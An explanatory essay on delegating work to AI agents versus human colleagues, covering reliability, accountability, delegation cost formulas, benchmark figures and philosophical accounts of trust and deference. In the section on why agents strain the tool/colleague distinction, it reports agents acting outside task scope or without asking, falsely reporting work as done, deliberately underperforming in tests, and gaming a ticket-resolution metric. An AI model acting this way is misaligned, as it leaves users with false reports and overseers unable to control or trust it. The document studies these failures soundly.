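# Trust, accountability and delegation: why an unreliable but capable tool differs from a capable colleague

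## What it means to delegate, rely, trust and hold to account

Delegation means giving another person or a tool a task and some freedom over how to do it. Most organised work depends on it, as do medicine, law and politics. Economists study delegation as a problem of incentives, philosophers study the trust it seems to call for, and engineers study how machines fail once people depend on them. These fields could mostly work separately while staff were easy to distinguish from equipment. AI agents have made that distinction harder to draw. They are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction, and people now give them work that would otherwise go to a junior employee.

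Take a manager whose firm buys from many suppliers. Before the firm signs a contract, someone must read the draft and mark clauses that could hurt the firm, such as unlimited liability or automatic renewal unless the firm objects in time. The manager can give these reviews to a colleague or to an AI agent. Suppose each has reviewed a hundred contracts and got ninety right.

The colleague and the agent have the same score, so the manager's remaining questions are mostly about the ten contracts each got wrong. Perhaps the colleague's mistakes all occurred in contracts under German law, so the manager can send those contracts elsewhere and stop worrying about the rest. Perhaps the agent's mistakes follow no pattern, and a second run over the same hundred contracts would produce a different ten. It could as easily be the other way round, since people have bad afternoons and software can fail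 consistently on one kind of document. The manager would also want to know how serious the mistakes were, because missing ten typing errors does less harm than missing one unlimited liability, and whether any warning came with them. A note reading "not sure about clause 14" gives the manager something to act on, unlike a confident wrong answer. It also matters whether anybody can find out why a clause was missed, whether the next review will go differently, and who has to explain the mistake to the board. Price is a factor too, including the manager's own hours if every review needs a second reading.

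### The terms

Delegation comes in degrees, depending on how much discretion the task leaves. An assistant told to "book the 9:40 to Leeds" has almost none, while one told to "get me to Leeds by noon, cheaply" has to choose how. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that some discretion is unavoidable with AI agents. People write their requests in ordinary language and leave most of the method unstated, so the software has to fill in the rest.

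*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, defines delegation more narrowly than as handing over a task with some freedom. Under its definition, splitting a job into parts and handing them out is not enough. Delegation must also assign authority and responsibility, which brings in accountability for the outcome. This describes a well-run office fairly, but it rules out delegating to a thing that cannot be responsible, and people who think about AI agents disagree about whether that is possible. The wider definition leaves the question open. It also calls the party who hands over the task the delegator, and the person or tool that receives it the delegate.

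Reliance is the least demanding attitude a delegator can have. To rely on something is to plan on the assumption that it will perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes this account from the philosopher Richard Holton and adds that such planning does not require certainty. Someone who sets an alarm clock for six and goes to sleep relies on the clock, even if they are slightly worried about the battery.

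Most philosophical accounts treat trust as reliance plus something else. A householder who gives a plumber the key and leaves for work relies on his skill, much as she relies on her clock. But she also expects him, as a person who has taken on her job, not to invent a second fault and charge for it. If he cheats her, she can reasonably feel betrayed, whereas she would only be disappointed if the clock stopped. Philosophers disagree about what the extra element is, with goodwill and commitment the leading candidates, and about whether a tool could ever be trusted in this sense. Some do without the extra element and treat trust as a judgment that the risk of relying is low.

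Accountability is more a relation between people than a state of mind. Someone must explain their conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. An employee who pays the wrong invoice has to tell her manager what happened, and the manager may accept the explanation, send her for training, or give her a warning. Trust and accountability often occur together, but either can exist without the other. A cat owner may trust a friend to feed the cat for a week with almost no formal accountability, while a new contractor on a tightly written contract is highly accountable but not yet much trusted.

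People often don't separate capability from reliability in ordinary speech. Capability is what a delegate can do, usually measured as its average success rate over a set of tasks. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it performs. A pocket calculator has very little capability, since it only does arithmetic, but it is very reliable. The same keys give the same result every time, and dividing by zero produces an error message instead of a plausible number. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a less capable one can be highly reliable within its limits.

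Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton based their account of reliability on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. Each of its four parts corresponds to something the manager wanted to know. Consistency means getting the same outcome when a task is repeated under the same conditions, such as processing the same contract twice. Robustness means coping with small changes that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded instruction or a different file format. Predictability is how well the delegate's confidence indicates whether it will succeed. Its best-known component is calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success. If a delegate is well calibrated, the claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues define safety narrowly, as how often the delegate breaks a rule and how much damage follows. Safety needs separate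 attention because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes a common pattern among AI agents in which most failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic.

The Princeton paper uses the same figure as the manager. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a system that works alone. This is a recommendation about deployment, not an experimental finding, and people who care only about expected results will want to see the costs before they agree.

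### Tools and colleagues in ordinary use

The practical difference between a tool, such as a spreadsheet, and a colleague is who sets the goal, who notices problems, who explains what happened and who bears the consequences.

With a tool, the user does all four. The person who builds a budget in a spreadsheet decides what the budget is for, chooses the formulas, and has to notice if the total looks absurd. If a wrong total goes to the board, the same person has to explain it, and blaming the spreadsheet is not much of an explanation. The firm may stop using the program, but the program is not worse off as a result.

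A colleague asked to review a contract works out what to look for and may question the goal itself, for instance by asking whether the firm should renew at all. She may notice, unasked, that the draft names the wrong subsidiary. If she misses a clause, she can explain her reasoning, and her standing in the firm is at stake. But many employees would return the contract without mentioning the wrong subsidiary. Organisation theorists speak of a zone of indifference, which Tomašev and colleagues describe as the range of instructions that people carry out without critical thought once they have accepted an authority.

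The contrast between a tool and an employee affects how people check work. In the Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles, an economist at Boston University, gives the example of a spreadsheet. A person who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks of it as her own, but if she started calling the spreadsheet Steve, she might come to believe that Steve had made it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) write in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* that managers expect to verify a tool's output themselves before signing off, whereas they supervise an employee's output and more naturally attribute its errors to the employee.

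"Colleague" also has a stricter sense. Betzler and Löschke (2021), in *Collegial Relationships*, argue that two people are colleagues if they share at least two of three things: the kind of work they do, the institution or purpose they work for, and their status or level of responsibility. On this account colleagues are peers, so a superior and a subordinate usually are not colleagues. If the contract reviewer reports to the manager, she is probably not the manager's colleague in this sense. The contract example needs only the loose sense, a person one works with. The strict sense matters when somebody claims that an AI system can be a colleague, because the claim could mean that the system does a colleague's work or that it has equal standing with the people who do that work.

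### Why AI agents strain the distinction

People normally have all four features and equipment normally has none, but the features can occur separately. A guide dog, for example, responds to trouble its owner cannot see and will refuse to lead them into traffic, but it will never explain a decision. AI agents have a new combination of the features, and they work in offices, where the rules are written for either tools or staff.

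A manager who asks an agent to "review this contract and tell me what to worry about" has set the goal only in outline. The agent's software then determines what counts as worrying, which other files to open and what to include in the summary. This is closer to briefing a junior lawyer than to using a spreadsheet. Accordingly, people complain about agents in the way they complain about staff. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, from January 2025 to June 2026, for cases of bad conduct, excluding those where an agent could not do the job. They found 4,367 posts that described at least one case, with 6,623 separate failures in total. Of these failures, 7.5% were actions outside the scope of the task and 4.2% were consequential steps that an agent took without asking first. One user remarked that a human co-developer would have paused to ask.

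Agents look most like colleagues when they explain their work, but the likeness may mislead. An agent can give a fluent account of what it did, yet in 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues collected, the account described actions that never took place. In one case the agent reported finishing a job across 15 files, and the user later found that one of them had not changed. The failures came from Reddit complaints, so the percentage doesn't measure how often agents fail, and the classifier that sorted the posts missed about a third of the relevant labels in a validation sample. The researchers then showed scenarios to 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so the ranking is rough. As with any tool, the user still has to notice failures, but if the ranking is about right, the user is poorly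 placed to notice the most severe ones.

Ideas about a human delegate's motives also fit AI agents awkwardly. Economists' standard worry about delegation, the principal-agent problem, is that the delegate has its own aims and knows things the delegator does not. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but add that models in controlled tests have adjusted their behaviour strategically, for instance by underperforming on purpose. Similar trouble can arise without any agenda, when the objective people gave the system is a poor stand-in for what they wanted. A Reddit user described an agent whose operators measured how quickly it resolved support tickets. It began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed a fix. A clerk chasing a bonus might do the same, but the employer could change the bonus or threaten dismissal. It is not obvious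 what the equivalent would be for the agent.

Businesses increasingly describe AI agents as colleagues. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,102 people in organisations around the world in spring 2025, and 76% regarded AI agents as more like a coworker than a tool. The report itself describes agents more carefully, as something firms own like a tool but have to supervise like a worker. Boston Consulting Group, which advises firms on adopting AI, sponsored the research and supplied some of its authors. The 76% figure also measures how executives talk, which is not good evidence about what the systems are.

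Such talk may still have effects. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, by Krass, describes a study in which Wiles and her team surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% already framed AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% worked for companies that listed AI agents on their organisation charts. The researchers also gave the managers five documents with deliberate errors to review, telling some that the author was an unnamed AI tool, some that it was a human team member called Alex, and others that it was an AI team member called Alex-3. Across the whole group, the label made no statistically significant difference. But among managers whose firms already had AI agents on the chart, those who reviewed Alex-3's work caught about 16% fewer errors than those who believed they were reviewing a tool's, and they placed more of the responsibility on the AI. This subgroup result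 comes from a paper still marked as preliminary, so it is suggestive at best. It does illustrate a problem that Wiles and colleagues call an accountability wedge. A firm can reward, retrain or sanction an employee but not, in any ordinary sense, an AI system, so people may come to blame something that cannot answer for its actions while they remain responsible themselves.

### Four views, and where they part

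There are four competing views of what makes delegation reasonable in cases like the manager's. On the expected-results view, the manager should choose the delegate with the better expected outcome, after accounting for errors, checking and fees, and nothing else about the delegate matters in itself. On the trust view, some work requires trust as well as reliance, and trust requires a person, or at least something capable of goodwill or commitment. On the answerability view, a delegate must be able to answer for the work, which means explaining it, facing judgment and bearing consequences. On the colleague view, an AI system can be a colleague, because being a good colleague depends largely on how one behaves at work.

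The views can agree about many cases. An expected-results theorist may prefer the human reviewer if the agent's mistakes are expensive, and a defender of answerability may be content with the agent if a named person signs every review. They disagree on more specific questions. One is whether it is a defect in its own right that the agent would give a different verdict on some contracts if the manager ran them again tomorrow, or whether this matters only if it lowers the average or raises the cost. If the reviewer misses one glaring clause, the manager might learn something quite different from the miss depending on whether a person or an AI agent made it. She could also read every review herself, but people dispute how much of the unreliability this removes and whether it leaves anything worth delegating. And when a bad contract gets through and the firm loses money, the manager, the firm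 or the company that built the agent might have to answer for it, though some fear that nobody will.

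## The view that only expected results matter

On the expected-results view, the manager should have her contracts reviewed in whichever way costs least, counting the cost of mistakes. The firm pays for reviews to catch bad clauses. If the agent catches more of them for the same money, choosing the colleague means the firm signs more bad contracts, and the manager would struggle to say what it got in return. A patient waiting for someone to read a scan has even less reason to prefer the less accurate reader. By the same reasoning, the manager should use the colleague if the colleague does better once every cost is counted, even if the agent is faster.

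### A rule for handing work over

Ethan Mollick, a business school professor at the University of Pennsylvania, turned this view into a working rule in *Management as AI superpower* (One Useful Thing, 2026). His rule uses three quantities: how long the task would take you, how likely the AI is to produce something acceptable on a given attempt, and how long it takes you to request, wait for and evaluate the work.

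Call these H, p and C. Suppose you hand over the task, check the result, and do the task yourself if the result is no good. You always pay C, and with probability 1 − p you pay H as well, so the expected cost is C + (1 − p)H. Doing the task yourself costs H. Handing over is cheaper when C is less than pH, or in other words when

p > C/H.

If a task takes ten hours and the overhead is two, a 20% chance of success is enough to break even. If a task takes an hour and checking takes half an hour, the chance has to be above 50% to save any time, and at 60% the expected saving is only six minutes.

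Retrying after a failure does not change this threshold if every attempt has the same independent chance of success. You then need 1/p attempts on average, for an average total of C/p, which is less than H under the same condition. Above the threshold, repeated attempts are better than a single one. But independence is a strong assumption. If the tool failed because this contract is beyond it, the fifth attempt will be as bad as the first, and you will have had to check all five.

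Mollick took his figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of how well AI models do professional work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each modelled on an experienced professional's actual work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a legal brief and a nursing care plan as examples. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work from a model and a human professional.

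Mollick reports that the professionals needed seven hours per task on average, the experts needed about an hour to check a result, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models tied or beat the human 72% of the time. He concludes that trying the AI first on every task and redoing the failures by hand would save three hours per task on average.

With H = 7 and p = 0.72 in the formula, redoing the failures takes 0.28 × 7 = 1.96 hours per task. A saving of three hours then leaves about two hours for C. One is the hour of checking, and the other presumably covers writing instructions, waiting and some rounding. Two hours is also reasonable given that Patwardhan and colleagues recorded an average of 109 minutes for an expert's first review of a piece of work, compared with 404 minutes to produce one. Mollick therefore counts the user's time fairly, but leaves out the harm from bad work that the user accepts by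 mistake.

Patwardhan and colleagues had already used the same formula on earlier models. In their results, reviewing took 27% as long as doing the task (109 minutes out of 404), so a model with negligible running time has to win more than about 27% of comparisons to save any time.

| Model | Comparisons won | Speed against an expert, ignoring review | Speed with one attempt, review and redoing failures |
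|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-4o falls well below the threshold, so an expert using it would finish later than one working alone. The o4-mini model is just above the threshold and saves almost no time. Later models have replaced all four, which changes p but not how the time saved is calculated. People tend to be most impressed by the third column, which has little to do with whether delegation saves time.

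### What the success rate measures

The 72% is the rate of winning or tying against another professional's work, which is in some ways a stricter test than whether you can use the work. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to look at comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, the experts most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a model could lose a comparison because of who happened to grade it.

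For other reasons, the figure is too high. GDPval's prompts include all the necessary context, whereas a manager who asks for a contract review may forget to mention that the firm promised the supplier exclusivity last year. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Win rates also fell as tasks got longer, which matters for Mollick's rule because a low C/H makes delegation look most attractive on long tasks.

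SemiAnalysis, a research firm, published a much harder test called GDPx in November 2026. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, SemiAnalysis objects that GDPval gives the model every detail it needs, while gathering those details is a large part of the work in real jobs. In GDPx's finance example, the model has to find the facts of a private equity deal in about 2,000 files. The best model scored 12% overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and in law.

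menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* identifies the best model as Claude Opus 5.5 and points out that some fields in GDPx use graded marks instead of pass or fail, so 12% isn't strictly a chance of success. If it were one, handing over would pay only when the overhead came to less than about an eighth of the time needed to do the task. The fee would also start to matter. menow.fr puts the cost of running Opus 5.5 at $51.41 per task, while GPT-5's fee for a GDPval task was under a dollar.

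The success rate was 72% on one set of office tasks and 12% on another, so the manager can't take p from a published table. She has to measure it on her own contracts, with the files and instructions she would actually supply. This makes the rule harder to apply, but it isn't an objection to the view behind it.

### Errors that get past the check

Mollick's rule assumes that the user recognises bad work when she sees it. If she sometimes doesn't, the rule needs two more quantities. Let m be the share of bad work that checking misses, and L the average loss, in hours, from each piece of bad work that gets through. A failure now leads either to redoing the task, at cost H, or to the loss L, and the expected cost becomes

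C + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mL].

With H = 7, C = 2, p = 0.72 and perfect checking (m = 0), the expected time is 3.96 hours, which gives Mollick's saving of about three hours. If checking instead misses a fifth of the bad work and each miss wastes 70 hours, the expected time rises to 2 + 0.28 × (5.6 + 14) = 7.49 hours. Delegating then takes longer than the 7 hours needed to do the task oneself, even though the tool's success rate is unchanged.

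A few disasters are enough to raise the average loss from a missed failure to 70 hours, even on a task that takes seven. The experts who looked at GPT-5's failures rated roughly 3% of them catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. If an ordinary missed failure takes 10 hours to repair and a catastrophic one takes 2,000, and if people miss both kinds equally often, the average is 0.97 × 10 + 0.03 × 2,000, or just under 70. Catastrophic failures account for 60 of those hours. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

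Under the extended formula, either a better tool or more careful checking would make delegation worthwhile again. At p = 0.9 the total time is back to 3.96 hours even though checking still misses a fifth of the bad work, so in this example raising the success rate by 18 points saves as much time as perfect checking would. If an extra hour of review halved the misses, C would rise to 3 and m would fall to 0.1, for a total of 6.72 hours, which is slightly better than doing the task alone. The value of m depends on how well people catch errors in practice, and a manager who underestimates it can conclude that delegation saves time when it doesn't.

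A defender of the expected-results view should also object that the comparison so far is unfair to the tool, because it counts the tool's errors that get through but none made by the person who works alone. Patwardhan and colleagues make the same simplification: they ignore the chance that the human's work is unusable too, and the time that someone would normally spend reviewing it. Suppose that in 2% of tasks the person working alone lets through an error that wastes 70 hours. Working alone then takes an expected 7 + 0.02 × 70 = 8.4 hours per task. Delegation takes 7.8, allowing for the same 2% on the tasks that she redoes, so it is again the faster option. With these figures, delegation is faster once her own rate of serious errors passes about 0.9%, and many tired professionals must have a higher rate than that.

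### What the sum can include

People who prefer a human reviewer often say they want someone who admits doubt, who learns, or who will be there when things go wrong. The expected-results theorist can agree that these matter and include them in the calculation. Suppose a colleague and an agent both get 90% of reviews right, with H = 7 and L = 70 as before. The colleague writes notes like "not sure about clause 14", so the manager misses a tenth of the colleague's bad reviews. The agent sounds equally confident about everything, and the manager misses three tenths of its bad reviews. Leaving C aside, failures lose an average of 1.33 hours per review with the colleague and 2.59 with the agent. The manager should choose the colleague unless the agent saves her at least 1.26 hours per review in other ways, with any savings in wages and fees converted to hours.

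A colleague's other advantages can be counted elsewhere in the calculation. If she improves with feedback, p will rise over the year. If fear of a bad appraisal makes her careful, that also raises p. If an outside law firm carries insurance that pays for its mistakes, the client's L is lower. Someone the manager knows well may need fewer instructions and less supervision, which lowers C. The calculation can even include a dislike of surprises, because a firm that one large loss could bankrupt should give that loss more weight than its size in hours suggests.

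On this view, the fact that the reviewer is a person does not count in itself, so if the agent could match every one of these numbers, the manager would have no reason to prefer the colleague for this task. Critics can reply that some of the numbers depend on facts about persons that no tool could reproduce, or that the sum measures the wrong thing. But they need to explain what the sum leaves out, and saying that the reviewer is a colleague does not yet explain it.

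### Deferring as letting someone else decide

The formulas so far apply to delegates whose work someone inspects before using it. An agent that pays invoices or answers customers may act before anyone checks. The delegator then has to decide in advance whether to let the delegate's judgment replace her own in decisions she can't yet list. Philosophers who work with probability have a theory of when this is reasonable.

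In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that deferring to an expert means preferring that the expert decide for you. You defer if, for any decision you might face, you expect to do at least as well by choosing the option that looks best on the expert's probabilities as by using your own. They call this condition Value. The expert supplies only the probabilities and the aims remain yours, so the theory sets aside the problem of delegates who pursue their own ends. "Expert" covers anything worth deferring to, including objective chances and a person's own evidence. The expert need not be a person, which suits the expected-results view.

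An older and more obvious account of deference is a principle called Reflection. It tells you that, once you learn the expert's probabilities, you should adopt them. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, your own probability should become 70%. In symbols,

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ,

where π stands for your probabilities, P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of probabilities.

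Reflection fails for experts who doubt themselves. Suppose a surgeon is 80% sure that she is the best judge of a case. Conditional on her being the best judge, you should be certain that she is. But Reflection requires you to adopt the best judge's opinion and be only 80% sure, which contradicts that certainty. So Reflection would rule out deferring to anyone who might have such doubts, and most people worth listening to have them.

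A popular repair, New Reflection, requires you to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this permits too much. For example, an "expert" might always give a probability of only 20% to whichever of two possibilities is true. Someone undecided between the two can satisfy New Reflection, because an expert who learned which opinions were the expert's would also learn which possibility was true. But if he let this expert bet for him, he would lose every time.

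The principle that Dorst and colleagues defend is Total Trust. It says that if you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least a certain number, your own estimate should then be at least that number. In symbols, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t,

where Eπ is your estimate and E is the expert's. The same holds in reverse for low estimates. The quantity can be anything with a numerical value, such as inches of rain or the profit from a contract, and a plain claim counts as a quantity that is 1 if true and 0 if false. Total Trust does not require you to match the expert's figure. You only have to end up on the same side of the line.

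They prove that Total Trust and Value are equivalent, at least where the number of possibilities is finite. One direction of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose Total Trust fails for some bet, so that you would value the bet at less than t even after learning that the expert values it at t or more. Then suppose the expert must choose between the bet and a fixed payment that is above your valuation and just below t. Whenever she values the bet at t or more, she takes it, but you would rather have had the payment. So there is at least one decision that you should not leave to her.

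A second equivalence is that you totally trust an expert about a quantity exactly when you expect her estimate to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she actually believes. Many measures meet this condition, and they penalise errors differently, so expecting the expert to do better on just one is not enough.

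### A forecaster worth following

Most deference is local. People rely on a weather forecaster about rain but not, as Dorst and colleagues remark, about what to do with ageing bananas. Local deference shows how Total Trust differs from Reflection even when the expert has no doubts about herself.

Suppose that you give rain a probability of 40%, and that you know the following about a forecaster called Alice.

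| Alice's forecast | Share of days | Days of this kind on which it rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | all |
| 75% | 25% | 70% |
| 25% or less | 70% | 25% |

The numbers are consistent, since 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4. You don't reflect Alice, because when she says 75%, she is slightly overconfident and you move only to 70%. But you can totally trust her about rain. If you learn only that her forecast is at least 75%, your probability becomes exactly 75%, because the days when rain is certain offset her overconfidence on the others. If you learn only that her forecast is 25% or less, your probability becomes 25%. The condition for total trust holds throughout as long as it never rains when she says 0%.

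Now somebody offers you a bet each day that wins 100 if it rains and loses 100 if it doesn't. On your own, you would expect to lose 20 by accepting, so you decline and get nothing. Alice would accept whenever she thinks rain is more likely than not, which is on 30% of days. It rains on three quarters of those days, so the average gain when she accepts is 50. Letting her decide is therefore worth 0.3 × 50 = 15 per day to you.

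Her overconfidence does lead to losses on less generous bets. One such bet wins 28 if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't. When Alice says 75%, she accepts, expecting to gain 3, but it rains on only 70% of those days, so the bet loses 2 on average. When she is certain, it wins 28. Over all days, her decisions bring in an average of 0.05 × 28 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.9, which is still better than the 0 you would get by deciding alone. You could do better still by hearing her forecast and then deciding yourself, since you would accept only when she was certain and make 1.4 on average. Handing the decision over is therefore the second best of the three arrangements. It may still be the right choice when nobody has time to consult her, or when consulting her costs more than the difference of 0.5.

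### When better average accuracy is not enough

Alice is only mildly overconfident, so she is still worth deferring to. But there can be decisions you should not hand over to a delegate, even one who is much more accurate than you on average.

Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions about contracts, such as whether a supplier can raise prices without notice. It is right 80% of the time but always reports 99% confidence. Signing without checking its answer saves the firm £1,000 if the answer is right and costs £10,000 if it is wrong. An agent that trusted the reported confidence would sign, because it would calculate an expected gain of 0.99 × £1,000 − 0.01 × £10,000 = £890. The true expected value is 0.8 × £1,000 − 0.2 × £10,000 = −£1,200. A manager who had not read the contract would know she was only guessing, so she would decline and lose nothing.

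So the firm would do better to leave this decision to the manager, even though she is less accurate than the tool. In terms of Total Trust, she knows that when the tool's probability is 99%, hers should be 80%. This bet breaks even at about 91%, and on any bet that breaks even between 80% and 99%, the tool will make a choice that she should reject.

The manager might have checked the usual accuracy scores and still missed the problem. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The tool scores about 0.20 and the manager's guess of 50% scores 0.25, so the tool looks more accurate. The logarithmic score, another common measure, penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. On that measure the tool scores about 0.93 and the manager 0.69, so the order reverses, even though both measures reward honesty. Dorst and colleagues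 make the general point that expecting an expert to have a better Brier score on each claim does not guarantee even a weak form of trust that applies only to single claims.

This correction fits within the expected-results view, because the decision to delegate was bad on account of its expected result. The example does show that a manager should not infer expected results from average success rates alone, such as 80% against 50%. A delegate that acts without supervision needs confidence that roughly matches how often it succeeds, at least near the probabilities at which its decisions would change.

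If the tool is consistently right 80% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, the manager can easily remove the loss by instructing it to sign only deals that would be profitable on average at 80%. She could also make the decisions herself and treat the tool's estimates as advice to be discounted. Neither works well if the tool's overconfidence varies between kinds of contract in ways she hasn't measured. Measured calibration is therefore directly relevant to which decisions to leave to AI agents, and a vendor's accuracy figure can't replace it.

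### Keeping one's own evidence

Alice's case suggested that hearing an expert's advice and then deciding for oneself can be better than handing over the decision. Philosophers who write about expertise disagree about whether people should try to do this. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out both sides of the debate for AI systems that have a proven advantage over their users in some field.

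One side, which Lange calls AI Preemptionism, holds that the system's output should replace the user's own reasons. Its argument is based on track records. If the system is right more often than you are, mixing your judgment into its output will tend to make the result worse. This is the expected-results view applied to belief, and it has some force. If a tool gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right and a doctor gets 80, a doctor who overrides the tool every time they disagree will still get 80, the same as she would without it.

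Lange prefers a total evidence account, on which the output is one reason among others, usually a weighty one. He worries that a system's general success will lead people to assume that it has already considered whatever they know, when it may have had no access to it. An AI system also gives few outward signs of error, such as hesitation. And a doctor who adopts an opaque system's diagnosis gives up her own reasons and gets none in exchange. As a practical rule, he would have users defer unless they find at least one of four grounds for holding back:

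- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or of recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has an independent reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

For the contract manager, these might be a contract governed by foreign law, a known habit of missing renewal clauses, an objection from an experienced in-house lawyer, and a phone call in which the supplier mentioned it was about to be sold.

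Much of the disagreement is about how well people choose when to override the tool. When the doctor and the tool disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis, exactly one of them is right, so overriding helps if she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it. Across all disagreements she is right less than half the time, since the tool has the better record. But she could easily be right more than half the time in the few cases where she knows something the tool was not given. Lange's fourth ground is meant to identify those cases. Whether it succeeds depends on how well the doctor can tell a reason the tool missed from one she merely finds persuasive. The track-record argument is appealing because of the suspicion that people are bad at this.

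The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Under Lange's rule, a user who finds none of the four grounds defers, which on an ordinary day looks just like preemption. The difference is that she must keep enough knowledge of the field to recognise an exception. Lange counts this as an advantage, because experts who always defer may lose the skill to notice when the system is wrong. An expected-results theorist can accept that too. Lost skill raises m, the share of bad work that checking misses, and H, the time the expert will need when she has to do the job herself. Staying in practice takes hours now and saves some later, so the theorist includes both in the sum.

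Lange also concedes that few current AI systems would easily meet the conditions for deference, which require sustained accuracy in the system's field, ongoing checks of that accuracy, and a way for users to detect exceptions. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation can come close.

### The wish to keep the decision

Everything so far treats a decision as a way of getting a result. A person might also want to make a decision for its own sake. Imagine an investor who can either pick one of two funds herself or let an adviser pick. She knows that her chances of each payment are the same either way, and that picking takes her no effort.

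If she cared only about payments, she would not mind who picked. But suppose she would pay up to £50 to pick for herself. Making the choice is then worth £50 to her, apart from any payment it brings in, and an adviser who wants the job has to offer results worth over £50 more than her own.

The formulas can include such a preference. If keeping the decision is worth v hours to you, you delegate only when the expected saving exceeds v hours. With Mollick's figures and perfect checking, the saving is about three hours, so it is rational for someone who values control at four hours to do the task herself. But with v added, the view is no longer that only the quality of the work and the time it takes matter, because v would stay the same even if the delegate were flawless.

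Whether a preference for control should count also depends on whose it is. A person who likes planning her own holidays has a good reason not to give the job to an agent, however well the agent plans. But when a manager reviews contracts because she enjoys control, the firm pays for that enjoyment without benefiting from it, so an expected-results theorist would tell her to leave v out of the firm's calculation. The size of v may also depend on the delegate. Someone might pay less to keep a decision from software than from another person if she partly dislikes being under someone else's will, or more if she minds losing control to something that has no will.

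## Whether a tool can be trusted or only relied on

Suppose the manager's colleague, rushing to catch a train, returns a contract unread with a note saying "looks fine", and so misses an unlimited liability clause. The AI agent misses the same kind of clause in another contract, and the firm loses the same amount both times. The expected-results view counts the two failures equally. Many philosophers of trust think they differ, because the colleague let the manager down, whereas the agent just didn't work.

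### Betrayal as a test

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier started from the problem that nobody can guard a stamp collection at all times, so people have to leave things that matter to them in the care of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguished trust from reliance by whether a failure could be a betrayal, as when a plumber cheats a customer, or only a disappointment, as when a clock stops.

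The test also distinguishes trusting a person from only relying on them. *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023) retells the story of Kant's neighbours, who could tell the time by his daily walk. They relied on him, but they would have had no complaint against him if he had missed a walk, since he had never offered to help them tell the time.

Betrayal is more than severe disappointment. The philosopher Kelsall imagines that Sally tells Joanne a dark secret and Joanne tells Arabella, who dies in a car accident before telling anyone else. Sally loses nothing, yet Joanne has betrayed her by disregarding her dependence on Joanne. Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, argues that people can betray trust even while doing what they were supposed to do, for instance if they do it only under coercion. This doesn't seem possible with a tool, because nobody asks about a spreadsheet's motives if it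 adds up correctly. Because betrayal doesn't depend on a bad outcome, a calculation of expected results may well leave it out.

Baier argued that a person who trusts relies on the other's goodwill, and a tool has no will. Karen Jones defended a similar view in 1996. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her as holding that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". She counted firms and government bodies among the things with wills. Her argument therefore doesn't rule out trust in every possible AI system, and anyone who uses it against trusting today's AI agents has to show that those agents lack a will in her sense.

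Goodwill turned out not to explain trust well. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill to get her money but doesn't trust her. Zac Cogley answers that trusting someone involves thinking they owe us goodwill, which the trickster doesn't think. But people trust strangers without assuming any particular goodwill, and a patient may trust a doctor simply because the doctor is professional. Jones first widened "goodwill" to include conscientiousness, then gave up the account because the widened term meant little more than having some positive motive.

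The betrayal test is hard to reconcile with what philosophers call therapeutic trust. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to misuse it, hoping the loan will make him more responsible. If he dents a door, they may be disappointed, but they can hardly feel betrayed by something they saw coming. Either this isn't trust, or trust doesn't always involve a risk of betrayal.

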